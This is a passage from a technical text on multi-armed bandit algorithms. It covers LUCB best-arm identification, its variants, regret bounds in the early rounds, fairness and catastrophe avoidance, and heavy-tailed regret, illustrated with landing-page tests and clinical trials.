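Page A leads. The challenger is B, because its upper bound of 0.70 is the highest among the other four. The default has a better average than B, but the company has tested it more, so its upper bound is closer to its average, at 0.68. The search ends when A's lower bound is higher than the upper bound of every other page. B's upper bound is still 0.21 above A's lower bound, so the search continues. LUCB shows A to one visitor and B to the next, whereas a rule that always showed the page with the highest upper bound would show only A. After more visitors, B's upper bound will probably drop below 0.68, and the default will become the challenger.

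If the company wanted the two best pages, the top group would be A and the default. The default would then be the leader, because its lower bound is the lower of the two, and B would still be the challenger.

### Why LUCB seldom names the wrong arm

Suppose LUCB is looking for one arm and stops with an arm $b$ whose mean is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best. The best arm is then outside the top group, so its upper bound is no higher than the challenger's. By the stopping rule, the challenger's upper bound is less than $b$'s lower bound plus $\varepsilon$. If the intervals of $b$ and the best arm both contained the true means, the best mean would be less than $\mu_b+\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one of the two intervals does not contain its arm's true mean.

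The last step is to show that interval failures are rare. For an arm with $u$ plays in round $t$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error in the relevant direction by $\delta/(1.25\,nt^4)$. The proof then sums these probabilities over all possible play counts and all rounds, as the UCB1 proof does. The constant 5/4 in the half-width is just large enough to keep the total below $\delta/n$ for each arm, and so below $\delta$ for all arms together.

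This argument works for any way of choosing which arms to play. A company that showed its pages in a fixed rotation and used the same stopping rule would have the same protection against naming the wrong page. Playing the leader and the challenger only shortens the search.

### How many plays LUCB needs

To bound the length of the search, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues draw a line halfway between the $m$-th best mean and the next best. For the five pages with $m=1$, the line is at 0.55. An arm is settled once its whole interval lies on the correct side of the line.

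Leaving aside the rare cases where an interval lies entirely on the wrong side, at least one of the two arms that LUCB plays in any round is unsettled. If the leader's interval were entirely above the line and the challenger's entirely below it, their bounds would have separated and the search would have ended. Every round therefore makes progress on an arm that needs it. An arm settles after a number of plays proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to the sum of these terms over all arms. With a tolerance, LUCB does not have to resolve gaps smaller than about $\varepsilon/2$, and the sum becomes

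$$H=\sum_i\frac{1}{\max(\Delta_i,\varepsilon/2)^2}$$

For the best arm, whose regret gap is zero, $\Delta_i$ here means its lead over the runner-up. The smallest gap therefore counts twice, as in the formula that Kaufmann, in *Optimal Best Arm Identification*, gives for zero tolerance. The theorem states that the expected number of plays is less than

$$292\,H\ln\frac{H}{\delta}+16$$

In the five-page example with zero tolerance, the better page and the default contribute 100 each, and the three worse pages contribute 25 each:

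$$H=100+100+3\times25=275$$

Strictly, the theorem requires a positive tolerance. But any tolerance below 0.1 gives the same $H$ and still accepts only the better page.

With an error probability of 0.05, the bound is about 690,000 visitors, but the real number is likely to be much smaller. If every average stayed at its true mean, LUCB1 would stop after about 19,600 visitors, having shown the better page to 9,800 of them, the default to 7,150 and each worse page to 880. The bound is about 35 times too high in this case, so it is more useful for comparing problems than for planning a test. For example, halving all the gaps multiplies $H$ by four.

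A fixed plan can be quicker than LUCB if the company already knows the gap between the two best pages. The slides describe the simplest one, which plays each arm $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln(n/\delta)$ times and picks the arm with the highest average. If the company knows the gap is 0.1, it can set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ just below that, and the plan needs only about 4,600 visitors. This is fewer than LUCB needs because the plan checks the averages only once, so it can use narrower intervals. If the company doesn't know the gap and cautiously chooses a tolerance of 0.01, the plan needs about 460,000 visitors, while LUCB1 with the same tolerance would stop after roughly 16,000 (again ignoring luck).

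### Successive elimination

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour introduced an older method, successive elimination, in 2002. It plays every remaining arm equally often and permanently drops an arm once that arm's upper bound falls below the leader's lower bound. With LUCB1's half-widths, and if each page's observed average matched its true average, it would need about 21,600 visitors for the five pages, not many more than LUCB. But it would show each worse page to about 1,700 visitors, nearly twice as many as LUCB would.

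The difference can be larger in unlucky runs. If successive elimination drops the best arm by mistake, it can never correct the error. When the two best remaining arms have almost equal means, it may then take a very long time to separate them. LUCB makes no final decision about any arm until it stops. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues could therefore bound its average length over all runs, including those in which it gives the wrong answer. A similar bound for successive elimination held only with high probability.

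### Narrower intervals in lil'UCB and KL-LUCB

LUCB1's half-width depends on $\ln t$ because the proof adds up the probabilities of an error in each round. *lil' UCB* (Jamieson, Malloy and colleagues, 2013) narrows the intervals using the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a sum of random errors strays from zero in the long run. For $t$ independent errors with variance 1, the sum keeps returning to distances of about $\sqrt{2t\ln\ln t}$. An interval that has to hold forever must allow for distances this large, but it need not be much wider.

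The result is a method that needs at most on the order of

$$\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\ln(1/\Delta_i^2)}{\Delta_i^2}$$

plays, where LUCB has an ordinary logarithm of $H$. For a gap of 0.01, $\ln(1/\Delta^2)$ is 9.2 and $\ln\ln(1/\Delta^2)$ is only 2.2. Jamieson and colleagues also point to a 1964 theorem by Farrell, which implies that the double logarithm is unavoidable if the learner doesn't know how small the gaps might be.

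Like UCB1, lil'UCB always plays the arm with the highest upper bound, without also playing a challenger as LUCB does. It stops when the number of plays of one arm reaches a set multiple of the plays of all the others together. The suggested multiple is 9, so the arm it returns has received about 90% of the plays, whereas the leader in LUCB gets only half.

Jamieson and colleagues tested several methods on simulated problems with up to 10,000 arms. The UCB-type methods gathered enough information to identify the best arm at least twice as fast as successive elimination, although both kinds of method stopped at about the same time. Exponential-gap elimination, whose theoretical guarantee matches lil'UCB's apart from constants, was hardly better than playing all the arms in rotation. They did not test LUCB, so the experiments don't show whether lil'UCB is faster than LUCB in practice.

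KL-LUCB keeps LUCB's choice of arms and its stopping rule but changes the shape of the intervals. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, built the intervals from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as KL-UCB does for regret. For two arms with means $x$ and $y$, the number of plays then depends on the Chernoff information

$$D^*(x,y)=d(z,x)=d(z,y)$$

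where $d$ is again the divergence and $z$ is the point between $x$ and $y$ at which the two divergences are equal. In KL-UCB, the learner plays the best arm so often that its mean is almost known, and it only has to distinguish the bad arm from that number. In LUCB both means are uncertain, so the two intervals have to separate at some point in between.

This can save many samples for the two advertisements with click rates of 1% and 2%. The inverse of their Chernoff information is about 1,140, while the corresponding number for Hoeffding intervals, $2/\Delta^2$, is 20,000. For click rates of 50% and 60%, the two numbers are nearly the same, so the company with the five pages would gain very little.

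*A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (Mankoff, Nowak and Tánczos, 2017) combines these intervals with those of lil'UCB. It considers the *New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest, which gets about 5,000 entries. Readers rate the captions on a three-step scale, and the task is to find the funniest with as few ratings as possible. Most captions get ratings close to the bottom of the scale, so their ratings vary little and divergence-based intervals are much narrower.

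Their method, lil-KLUCB, also improves how LUCB handles large numbers of arms. LUCB1 widens every interval as the number of arms, $n$, grows. Mankoff and colleagues use the error probability $\delta/(n-1)$ only for the leader's lower bound and use $\delta$ for the challengers' upper bounds. As a result, the number of arms adds a logarithmic factor only to the plays of the best arm. Their theorem guarantees that lil-KLUCB identifies the best arm with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

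The combined savings can be very large in extreme cases. Suppose the best of 5,000 arms has a mean of 1 and the other arms' gaps are spread evenly up to 1. The sum of the inverse squared gaps is then about 41 million, while the corresponding sum for the Chernoff information is at most about 91,000.

### Choosing settings for a solver

A recent application of LUCB is tuning the settings of computer programs. In *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, Devon Graham, Eros Rojas Velez and Kevin Leyton-Brown work with programs that solve the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A solver may have dozens of settings, and a bad combination can make it many times slower.

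Each combination of solver settings is an arm, and playing it means running the solver on one problem. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the running time increases. An earlier method, COUP, always ran the combination with the highest upper bound. The new version runs two combinations each time: the one with the highest average and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. This is LUCB with $m=1$. Ordinary LUCB runs until the bounds separate, but this version keeps adding new combinations and, at any time, gives a limit on how far its recommendation might be from the best combination tried so far.

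In a test with 100 combinations for a solver called Spear, LUCB produced better guarantees than UCB for the same running time, with the largest advantage early in the search. Replacing COUP's Hoeffding intervals with divergence-based ones generally did more to improve the combination COUP recommended, while LUCB did more to tighten the guarantee.

They also compared the complete new version, COUP, with SMAC, a widely used tuning method that offers no guarantees. After four days on each of 80 pairs of solvers and problem sets, their results were within 10% of each other in 71 cases. Of the other nine, SMAC did better in five and COUP in four. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LUCB, because COUP also has a model that predicts which combinations are worth trying.

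LUCB can also search through complete plans for a series of decisions. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) considers problems in which each decision leads to a new branch of possible situations. It treats every complete plan as one arm and runs LUCB's rule on the plans.

### What happens to rewards during the search

LUCB suits solver runs well, because a slow run wastes only computer time. It is less suitable when the result of each play matters, because best-arm identification, as *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) defines it, counts the plays but not their rewards.

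With the same averages and 19,600 visitors, LUCB1's regret in the five-page example is about 1,240 clicks, compared with about 330 for UCB1. LUCB plays a challenger in every round, so half the visitors still see the challenger just before it stops. By then the challenger is usually the default, and the company is losing about 0.05 clicks per visitor. The loss continues until the search ends and the company shows everybody the better page.

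In this example, the average click rate over the whole search is about 0.54, well above the 0.45 that Zonlex needs, but LUCB does nothing to ensure this. In the first rounds the leader and the challenger may both be worse pages, and LUCB will show them no matter how little margin Zonlex has left. If one of the worse pages had a broken button and never got a click, LUCB would still show it to about 70 visitors. If the actions were treatments for patients, LUCB would keep giving one that looks inferior for as long as its upper bound made it the challenger.

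*Almost Optimal Variance-Constrained Best Arm Identification* (Hou, Tan and Zhong, 2022) adds a safety requirement on the final answer. Its method, VA-LUCB, looks for the arm with the highest mean among those whose variance is below a given threshold. A clinic might use it to find the dose with the best average effect among doses whose effects vary little between patients. VA-LUCB keeps confidence bounds on each arm's variance as well as its mean, and the number of plays it needs is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

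The threshold applies only to the dose that VA-LUCB recommends at the end. To find out that a dose is too variable, the clinic has to give it to patients, perhaps many times if the variance is only slightly above the threshold. A limit on the doses that patients receive during the trial is a different requirement, which a method can meet only by restricting which arms it plays.

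## What the regret theorems allow in the first rounds

LUCB puts no limit on what a company loses while it searches for the best page. For the five landing pages, UCB1's theorem guarantees that the expected regret, or average loss, is at most $200\ln n + 3$ clicks after $n$ visitors. This limit applies from the first visitor onward, but for a long time it is too high to be useful.

### The UCB1 bound in numbers

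The table compares the limit with the regret of two policies that learn nothing, one that always shows the default page and one that shows each visitor a random page. The estimates for UCB1 again assume that every page's average stays at its true mean.

| Visitors | UCB1's limit | Only the default | Random pages | UCB1, estimated | Lai–Robbins rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 924 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 57 |
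| 1,000 | 1,385 | 100 | 140 | 81 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 1,845 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 265 | 113 |
| 100,000 | 2,306 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 470 | 142 |

The company cannot lose more than 0.2 clicks per visitor, so its regret after 100 visitors is at most 20 whatever it does. The theorem's limit stays above the largest possible loss until about 9,100 visitors, and above the loss from random pages until about 13,600. It drops below the loss from always keeping the default only near 20,000 visitors. Before then, the theorem gives the company no reason to run UCB1 instead of keeping the default.

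Zonlex requires an average of at least 0.45 clicks per visitor, which is 0.15 below the best page's average, so the regret after $n$ visitors must never exceed $0.15n$. UCB1's theorem guarantees this only after about 12,600 visitors, and only as an average over many runs.

The bound of 1,845 clicks in 10,000 rounds is an upper limit on UCB1's loss, and the estimated loss is about a seventh of that. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes later proofs with smaller constants for the same family of rules. For UCB1, these proofs reduce the factor of 200 to 50, which makes the leading term about 460 at 10,000 rounds.

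The Lai–Robbins rate of $12.3\ln n$ is also hard to apply early on, because it is a minimum for every consistent rule only as $n$ goes to infinity. At 100 visitors the formula gives 57 clicks, nearly three times the largest possible loss, and at 1,000 visitors UCB1's estimated regret is slightly below the formula's value. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2018) shows the same thing in a simulation with six arms whose success rates run from 0.5% to 5%. The simulation used Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the rewards so far. Its regret stayed below the asymptotic minimum unless the number of rounds was extremely large.

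### A breach in the first round

UCB1 shows every page once before it compares any indices, and its regret theorem holds for any order of pages. If one of the pages with a click rate of 0.4 comes first, UCB1 breaks Zonlex's requirement of 0.45 in round one, even if the clicks aren't unlucky and every confidence interval holds.

A random order will probably break the requirement at some point in the first five rounds. Starting with any of the three worse pages breaks it immediately. Starting with the default helps, but two worse pages in a row after it still break the requirement. If we treat the three worse pages as interchangeable, 14 of the 20 possible orders break it.

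A shortfall of 0.05 clicks is trivial for a website, but a shortfall matters more when each round is a month of production with a new process rather than a single visitor. Wu and colleagues give the example of factories, since manufacturers often consider it too dangerous to depart far from established practice. Their Conservative UCB avoids the breach by playing the default action until it has built up a margin.

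UCB1 also improves slowly after the first pass. By the estimate used in the table, it has lost more clicks than the default-only policy at every point up to about 400 visitors.

### Why regret must grow linearly at first

Researchers had long believed that regret in a bandit problem has to start out linear. Mannor and Tsitsiklis had proved a weaker statement, that for every strategy there is some difficult problem on which this happens. Garivier and colleagues proved it for all bandit problems, on the condition that the strategy is reasonable in a sense they define. With $K$ arms and rewards of 0 or 1, the average number of plays of any bad arm $i$ satisfies

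$$\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] \ge \frac{n}{K}\left(1-\sqrt{2n\,d(\mu_i,\mu^*)}\right)$$

where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Lai–Robbins bound. As long as $n$ is at most $1/(8d)$, the square root is at most one half. The learner must then play the bad arm at least half as often as it would by choosing at random.

The proof again compares the real problem with an imaginary one in which the bad arm is slightly better than all the others. Let $p$ be the arm's average share of the plays in the real problem, and suppose it is below $1/K$, since otherwise there is nothing to prove. In the imaginary problem a reasonable strategy gives the arm a share of at least $1/K$. As in the Lai–Robbins proof, only plays of this arm help the learner tell the two problems apart. The evidence it collects is the number of plays, $pn$, times the divergence per play. This must be at least as large as the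 divergence between the two shares:

$$pn\,d(\mu_i,\mu^*) \ge d(p,1/K) \ge \frac{K}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K}-p\right)^2$$

Since $p$ is below $1/K$, the left-hand side is at most $n\,d(\mu_i,\mu^*)/K$. Solving for $p$ gives the theorem.

"Reasonable" here means that, on every problem and after any number of rounds $n$, the strategy has played each best arm at least $n/K$ times on average. Garivier and colleagues call this being smarter than the uniform strategy, and consider it a very mild condition that UCB, KL-UCB and Thompson sampling all meet. In the first round, though, the condition is strict, because any of the five pages could be the best and so each must have at least a one-in-five chance of coming first. UCB1 therefore meets the condition only if it tries the pages in random order. A learner that always starts with the default does not meet it, so the theorem does not rule out a cautious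 start. If the default isn't the best page, this learner's regret still grows linearly at first, but no faster than if the company had kept showing the default.

When the default's mean is 0.5 and the best page's is 0.6, $d$ is 0.0204 and the linear phase lasts about $1/(8d)$, or 6 rounds. If the default's mean were 0.59, the phase would last about 600 rounds. For two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.49, the formula gives 625 rounds, but Garivier and colleagues found in simulations that the real phase was probably longer.

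One reason the formula is too short is that it ignores the number of arms. A second theorem considers all the bad arms together. It requires the strategy to treat equally good best arms alike, and to play the best arms no less often when the other arms get worse. If there is one best arm, the bad arms must then get at least $(1-1/K)/2$ of the plays for the first $K/(8d)$ rounds, where $d$ now compares the worst arm with the best. The following figures assume that the best page has a mean of 0.6 and all the others are equally bad:

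| Gap | One bad page | All bad pages, 5 in total | All bad pages, 50 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 rounds | 30 rounds | 300 rounds |
| 0.01 | 600 rounds | 3,000 rounds | 30,000 rounds |

With 50 pages and a gap of 0.01, at least 49% of the first 30,000 visitors must see an inferior page. After this phase, the learner goes through a transition in which it begins to detect differences, and then enters the logarithmic phase that the classical theorems describe. Garivier and colleagues warn that learners may often not reach this last phase in practice, especially with many arms.

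The unavoidable loss in clicks is nevertheless small. With five pages and gaps of 0.1, the second theorem implies at least about 12 mistaken plays and a regret of 1.2. With gaps of 0.01, it implies at least about 1,200 mistaken plays, which together lose only about 12 clicks. A smaller gap prolongs the linear phase but reduces the loss from each mistake. The theorem is more worrying when the number of people who receive the inferior option matters in itself.

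### When the losses fall, and on whom

Regret depends on how many times each arm is played but not on the order. Suppose two learners each show a page that earns 0.4 on average to 100 of their 10,000 visitors and the best page to everyone else. Both have a regret of 20. The learner that spreads those 100 plays evenly stays above Zonlex's requirement once it has built a small margin, while the one that makes them all at the start earns an average of 0.4 for the first 100 rounds.

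The order matters even more when each round is a different person. In a clinical trial, the early patients bear most of the harm from trying worse drugs, while later patients get most of the benefit of what is learned. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that average results can be good even if a trial tests its drugs with little regard for the first patients. They propose replacing the ordinary average with the geometric mean of the patients' expected rewards. The difference between $\mu^*$ and this mean is the Nash regret, named after a welfare measure from economics.

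For example, suppose the best treatment cures 60% of patients. In one trial, the first 100 patients get a treatment that cures 6%, and the next 900 get the best one. In another, all 1,000 patients get a treatment that cures 54.6%. Both trials have an ordinary regret of 54 cures, but the geometric mean of the patients' chances of a cure is 0.477 in the first and 0.546 in the second.

Barman and colleagues show that standard UCB has no meaningful guarantee for Nash regret. If UCB tries the treatments in a fixed order and one of them never works, some patient has an expected reward of zero, which makes the geometric mean across all patients zero. Their own method starts by choosing among the $K$ treatments at random, so each early patient has at least a $1/K$ chance of getting the best one. This spreads the risk evenly among those patients but does not reduce it. With five treatments and 10,000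 patients, the formula in their simplest version would assign about 8,560 patients at random, although their theorem is for larger trials.

Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects to averaging over imaginary repetitions of a trial, because a trial happens only once and the average hides that a patient who had a fair chance of a good drug may still have received a useless one. Ghosh therefore takes the geometric mean of the mean rewards of the treatments used in each run. A single play of an arm with a mean of zero makes that run's geometric mean zero, so no method that tries every arm can have a general guarantee. Ghosh obtains a guarantee by assuming that every arm's mean is above some positive floor. The learner need not know the floor, but the assumption excludes useless treatments, which are the ones a cautious doctor would worry about.

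Some learning algorithms can also control which people bear the regret from exploration. Baek (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, studied trials with patients grouped by traits such as race or age. Baek found that policies with the lowest possible regret divide it in the least fair way, placing it on the most disadvantaged groups whenever possible. Baek also derived fairer policies that give up little total reward, and tested the approach on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.

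### Whether a loss can be undone

In the basic bandit model, an action affects only the reward of the current round. Every mistake is therefore recoverable by assumption, because the arms don't change and the learner can still play the best one in later rounds.

In sequential problems, actions change the situation the learner faces next, and some of these changes can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an example called "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner that enters Hell can never leave and cannot know beforehand which action leads there. No algorithm can guarantee small regret in such a problem without further assumptions. Some definitions of regret avoid this difficulty by comparing the learner only with the best it could still do from its current situation. Under these definitions, a learner in Hell incurs zero regret, because all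 its remaining actions are equally bad.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains why sublinear regret is the wrong goal when harm is irreparable. It treats the reward in each round as the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, and multiplies these probabilities instead of adding them. A regret of $\sqrt{n}$ is normally a good result, but over 10,000 rounds it is 100, or an average of 0.01 per round. A 1% risk of catastrophe in each of those rounds makes a catastrophe practically certain. For the learner to be safe, its total regret, not just its average, has to go to zero.

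A learner that learns only by trying actions can't achieve this, because an untried action may be disastrous and the data wouldn't show it. Confidence bounds don't help, since UCB favours the actions with the least data. Plaut and colleagues add a mentor whom the learner can ask, such as a human driver in a robotic vehicle. They prove that the total regret relative to the mentor and the rate at which the learner asks can both go to zero, if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is also fairly safe in similar ones. Without a restriction on the mentor's behaviour, a learner that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

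### Whether harm has a price in clicks

With UCB1, trying to solve these problems by giving serious harm a large negative reward can make them worse. Suppose one of the 0.4 pages has a fault that harms one visitor in a hundred, and the company counts each case as a loss of 100 clicks. Rewards now range from −100 to 1, so UCB1 has to multiply its bonus by 101 for the theorem to hold. The fault lowers the page's mean by about one click per visitor, but the bonus is still almost 10 after 2,000 plays.

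If the averages stay at their true means, UCB1 shows the faulty page to about 1,700 of the first 10,000 visitors and harms 17 of them. If the company had ignored the fault and counted only clicks, UCB1 would have shown the page to about 300 visitors and harmed 3. The penalty lowers the page's estimated value, but it also makes every estimate less certain, so UCB1 explores more. A bonus based on the rewards' observed spread would shrink faster, but the observed spread stays small until someone is harmed.

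The company can instead leave harm out of the reward and set a separate limit on harm. It then has to decide how much risk to accept, rather than how many clicks an injury is worth.

### When ordinary UCB is safe enough

A company with a busy website needs no extra protection when choosing among the five pages. By the estimate in the table, UCB1 never falls more than about two clicks behind the default-only policy, and after 10,000 visitors it is 735 clicks ahead. Insisting on a margin first would delay finding the better page in order to avoid a loss too small for the company to notice.

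The reply holds only if several conditions are met. The worst result of a single round must be small, later rounds must be able to make up for it, and enough rounds must remain for that to happen. Whoever bears the early losses should also receive the later gains, or at least have agreed to the arrangement. Many website tests meet these conditions, as do experiments inside a simulator, but most medical trials do not.

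Even small, reversible losses can be a problem for a company like Zonlex, which may run short of cash before it earns them back. Training in a laboratory doesn't always solve the problem either. Plaut and colleagues accept that one can set up a laboratory so that no mistake is permanent, but argue that a sufficiently general learner will later meet real-world situations that the laboratory did not include.

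## Proofs about rare large losses and wrong assumptions

A company can plan for losses in the early rounds because they happen in nearly every run. A far larger loss that happens in one run out of thousands is harder to plan for, and a theorem about average regret gives almost no indication of it. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that such runs are an unavoidable result of minimising average regret. Their main theorem covers what they call optimised algorithms, which are those that attain the Lai–Robbins bound, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling.

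### How a bad start can last

With KL-UCB and rewards of 0 or 1, a short calculation shows how a large loss comes about. Suppose the company has only the better page and the default, with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the first $k$ visitors to the better page do not click. The divergence $d(0,q)$ is $-\ln(1-q)$, so KL-UCB's index for that page in round $t$, with $c=0$, is

$$1-t^{-1/k}$$

Most visitors have seen the default by then, so its index is close to 0.5. The better page's index climbs back to 0.5 only when $t$ reaches $2^k$. Each further miss therefore doubles the time until KL-UCB tries the page again:

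| Misses in a row | Next try at about visitor | Clicks lost by then | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 800 | 7 in a million |

Each miss has probability 0.4, so the probability that the better page stays out until round $n$ is roughly $0.4^{\log_2 n}$, which equals $n^{-1.32}$. This falls only as a power of $n$ because a run of about $\ln n$ bad rewards is enough to cause a loss proportional to $n$.

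The opposite mistake, showing a bad page for $n$ rounds because it looks too good, is much less likely. The learner would have to get unusually high rewards from the page for a time proportional to $n$, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in $n$. Fan and Glynn proved that in runs with very large regret, the averages of the bad arms are almost always close to their true means, so the error is an underestimate of the best arm. UCB's bonus makes such underestimates rare, but an algorithm optimised for small average regret makes the bonus only as large as that goal requires.

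### The 1/x law

For many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, the theorem states that the regret $R_n$ of an optimised algorithm satisfies

$$P(R_n > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for all losses $x$ between $n^a$ and $cn$, where $a$ is any number between 0 and 1 and $c$ is a suitable constant. The sign $\approx$ means that the ratio of the logarithms of the two sides tends to 1. The theorem therefore gives the exponent, which is −1, but the actual probability can differ from $1/x$ by a sizeable factor. A loss ten times as large is only about ten times less likely, until $x$ approaches the largest loss possible in $n$ rounds.

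By Markov's inequality, an algorithm with logarithmic average regret loses more than $cn$ with probability at most its average regret divided by $cn$, which is of order $\ln n/n$. Optimised algorithms come close to this limit. These large losses barely affect the average, because a loss of size $n$ with probability $1/n$ adds only a constant to it.

An operator who dislikes large losses might want to keep the average squared regret small, but minimising the average regret does not ensure this. In a typical run the squared regret is of order $(\ln n)^2$, but Fan and Glynn's theorem implies that its average grows roughly as fast as $n$ or faster. More generally, for any power $p$ above 1, the average of $R_n^p$ grows at least about as fast as $n^{p-1}$.

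### The argument behind it

Like the Lai–Robbins proof, the proof compares the real problem with an imaginary one. Let the best arm have mean $\mu_1$ and the second-best $\mu_2$. In the imaginary problem, the first arm's mean is lowered to some value $m$ below $\mu_2$ and everything else stays the same, so the second arm is the best.

An optimised algorithm quickly loses interest in the first arm in this imaginary problem. In nearly every run it plays that arm about $\ln n/d(m,\mu_2)$ times and gives almost all other plays to the second arm. The same sequence of rewards can also occur in the real problem, where it is a disaster. Each reward from the first arm makes the sequence less likely there, by a factor that averages $e^{-d(m,\mu_1)}$ on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying over all plays of the first arm gives, apart from terms that do not affect the exponent,

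$$P(T_2(n) > cn) \;\gtrsim\; \exp\left(-d(m,\mu_1)\,\frac{\ln n}{d(m,\mu_2)}\right) = n^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)}$$

where $T_2(n)$ is the number of times the algorithm plays the second-best arm and $c$ is any fraction below 1.

Lai and Robbins used this kind of comparison to prove that a consistent learner must play an apparently bad arm at least a certain number of times. Fan and Glynn use the fact that an optimised algorithm plays it no more often than that. Only those plays can provide the evidence to correct a bad start, so if the algorithm keeps them to a minimum, the probability of missing the best arm is a fixed power of $1/n$.

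The value of $m$ is free, and the best lower bound comes from whichever $m$ makes the ratio in the exponent smallest. If rewards are normal with a known variance, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{\mu_1-m}{\mu_2-m}\right)^2$$

With means of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 1.44 for $m=0$, 1.14 for $m=-1$ and 1.02 for $m=-10$. It tends to 1 as $m$ goes to minus infinity, which gives the exponent of −1. A few very low rewards are almost as unlikely from an arm with a mean of 0.5 as from one with a mean of 0.6, so they hardly help the learner tell the two apart. If the standard deviation is 1, a first reward about 4.3 below the default's mean is enough to keep KL-UCB from choosing the better arm for 10,000 rounds.

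### How the tail depends on the rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, both arms produce the lowest value, 0, with positive probability. The ratio is smallest as $m$ approaches 0, where it equals $\ln(1-\mu_1)/\ln(1-\mu_2)$. For means of 0.6 and 0.5 this gives an exponent of about −1.32, the same exponent obtained by counting consecutive misses. A miss is less likely on the better page than on the default, so even a string of misses is some evidence about which page is which.

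For clicks, the tail is therefore lighter than $1/x$ but still a power law. The exponent is about −2.01 for two advertisements with click rates of 2% and 1%, and about −1.03 for rates of 50% and 49%. Fan and Glynn showed that the exponent approaches −1 as the gap between the two best arms shrinks, whatever the family of rewards.

For KL-UCB they also proved a matching upper bound, so the exponent is exact in these families. The second-best arm alone determines it. Suppose there were a third page, besides the default and the better page, with a click rate of 0.4. KL-UCB would stay on that page only if both of the others started badly, and the exponent for that event would be about −3.15.

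UCB1 explores more than an optimised algorithm. Its bonus is the one KL-UCB would use for normal rewards with a variance of 1, whereas the variance of a click is at most 1/4. Fan and Glynn give a general formula for running KL-UCB on rewards of a different kind from those it assumes, and with UCB1's bonus the formula gives an exponent of about −6.9 for the two pages. After 13 misses in a row, KL-UCB stops showing the better page until visitor 8,192, while UCB1 would need about 72 misses to do the same. A company that runs UCB1 on independent clicks can ignore this danger. The extra exploration that provides this protection is also part of the reason earlier sections estimated a larger regret for UCB1.

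### Earlier and later tail bounds

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári warned in *Tuning Bandit Algorithms in Stochastic Environments* (2007) that UCB methods look less attractive given the risk of doing much worse than average. In a fuller analysis, *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits* (2009), they proved that the regret of UCB methods concentrates around its usual size only at a polynomial rate, except when every reward from the best arm exceeds the mean of the second-best, so that the best arm cannot have an unlucky start.

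Their own method, UCB-V, has a bonus that depends on the observed variance and on a parameter $\zeta$, which sets how much it explores. As Audibert later summarised in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010), it satisfies

$$P(R_n \ge C\ln n) \le \left(\frac{C'}{\ln n}\right)^{\zeta/2}$$

for constants $C$ and $C'$ that do not depend on $n$. This bound falls very slowly. With $\zeta=1.2$, going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million doubles $\ln n$ and lowers the bound by only about a third. Audibert's explanation was that after roughly $\Omega$ unlucky draws, the method ignores the best arm for about $e^{\Omega}$ rounds. The distribution of regret then has a narrow peak of normal runs and a second, spread-out group of runs with unlucky starts.

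These results also included a lower bound on the tail but did not specify the exponent. Fan and Glynn gave the exponent and proved that the unlucky start is the typical cause.

Their exact results for KL-UCB assumed that the rewards belong to a family with one unknown parameter. In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (April 2026) removed that assumption for a generalisation of KL-UCB. The class of rewards they studied includes all rewards between two known limits, and unbounded rewards with a known limit on some moment of order slightly above 1. They proved that the exponent is at most −1 throughout this class, so the tail is never heavier than about $1/x$.

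Markov's inequality already gives this much for losses proportional to $n$. The new bound also covers losses just above $\ln n$, where Markov's inequality is much weaker. For rewards that take only a known, finite set of values, such as the three-step ratings in the *New Yorker* caption contest, Panda and Agrawal obtained an exact exponent that matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound. For general bounded rewards, the upper and lower bounds still differ, and the true tail may be lighter than $1/x$. Panda and Agrawal also left open the corresponding question for Thompson sampling.

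### When the rewards are noisier than assumed

All of these exponents assume that the algorithm's picture of the rewards is correct. Suppose KL-UCB expects normal rewards with variance $\sigma^2$, but the true variance is $\sigma_0^2$. The assumed variance determines how soon the algorithm gives up on an arm, and the true variance determines how likely the misleading rewards are. For two arms, Fan and Glynn proved that the exponent becomes

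$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}$$

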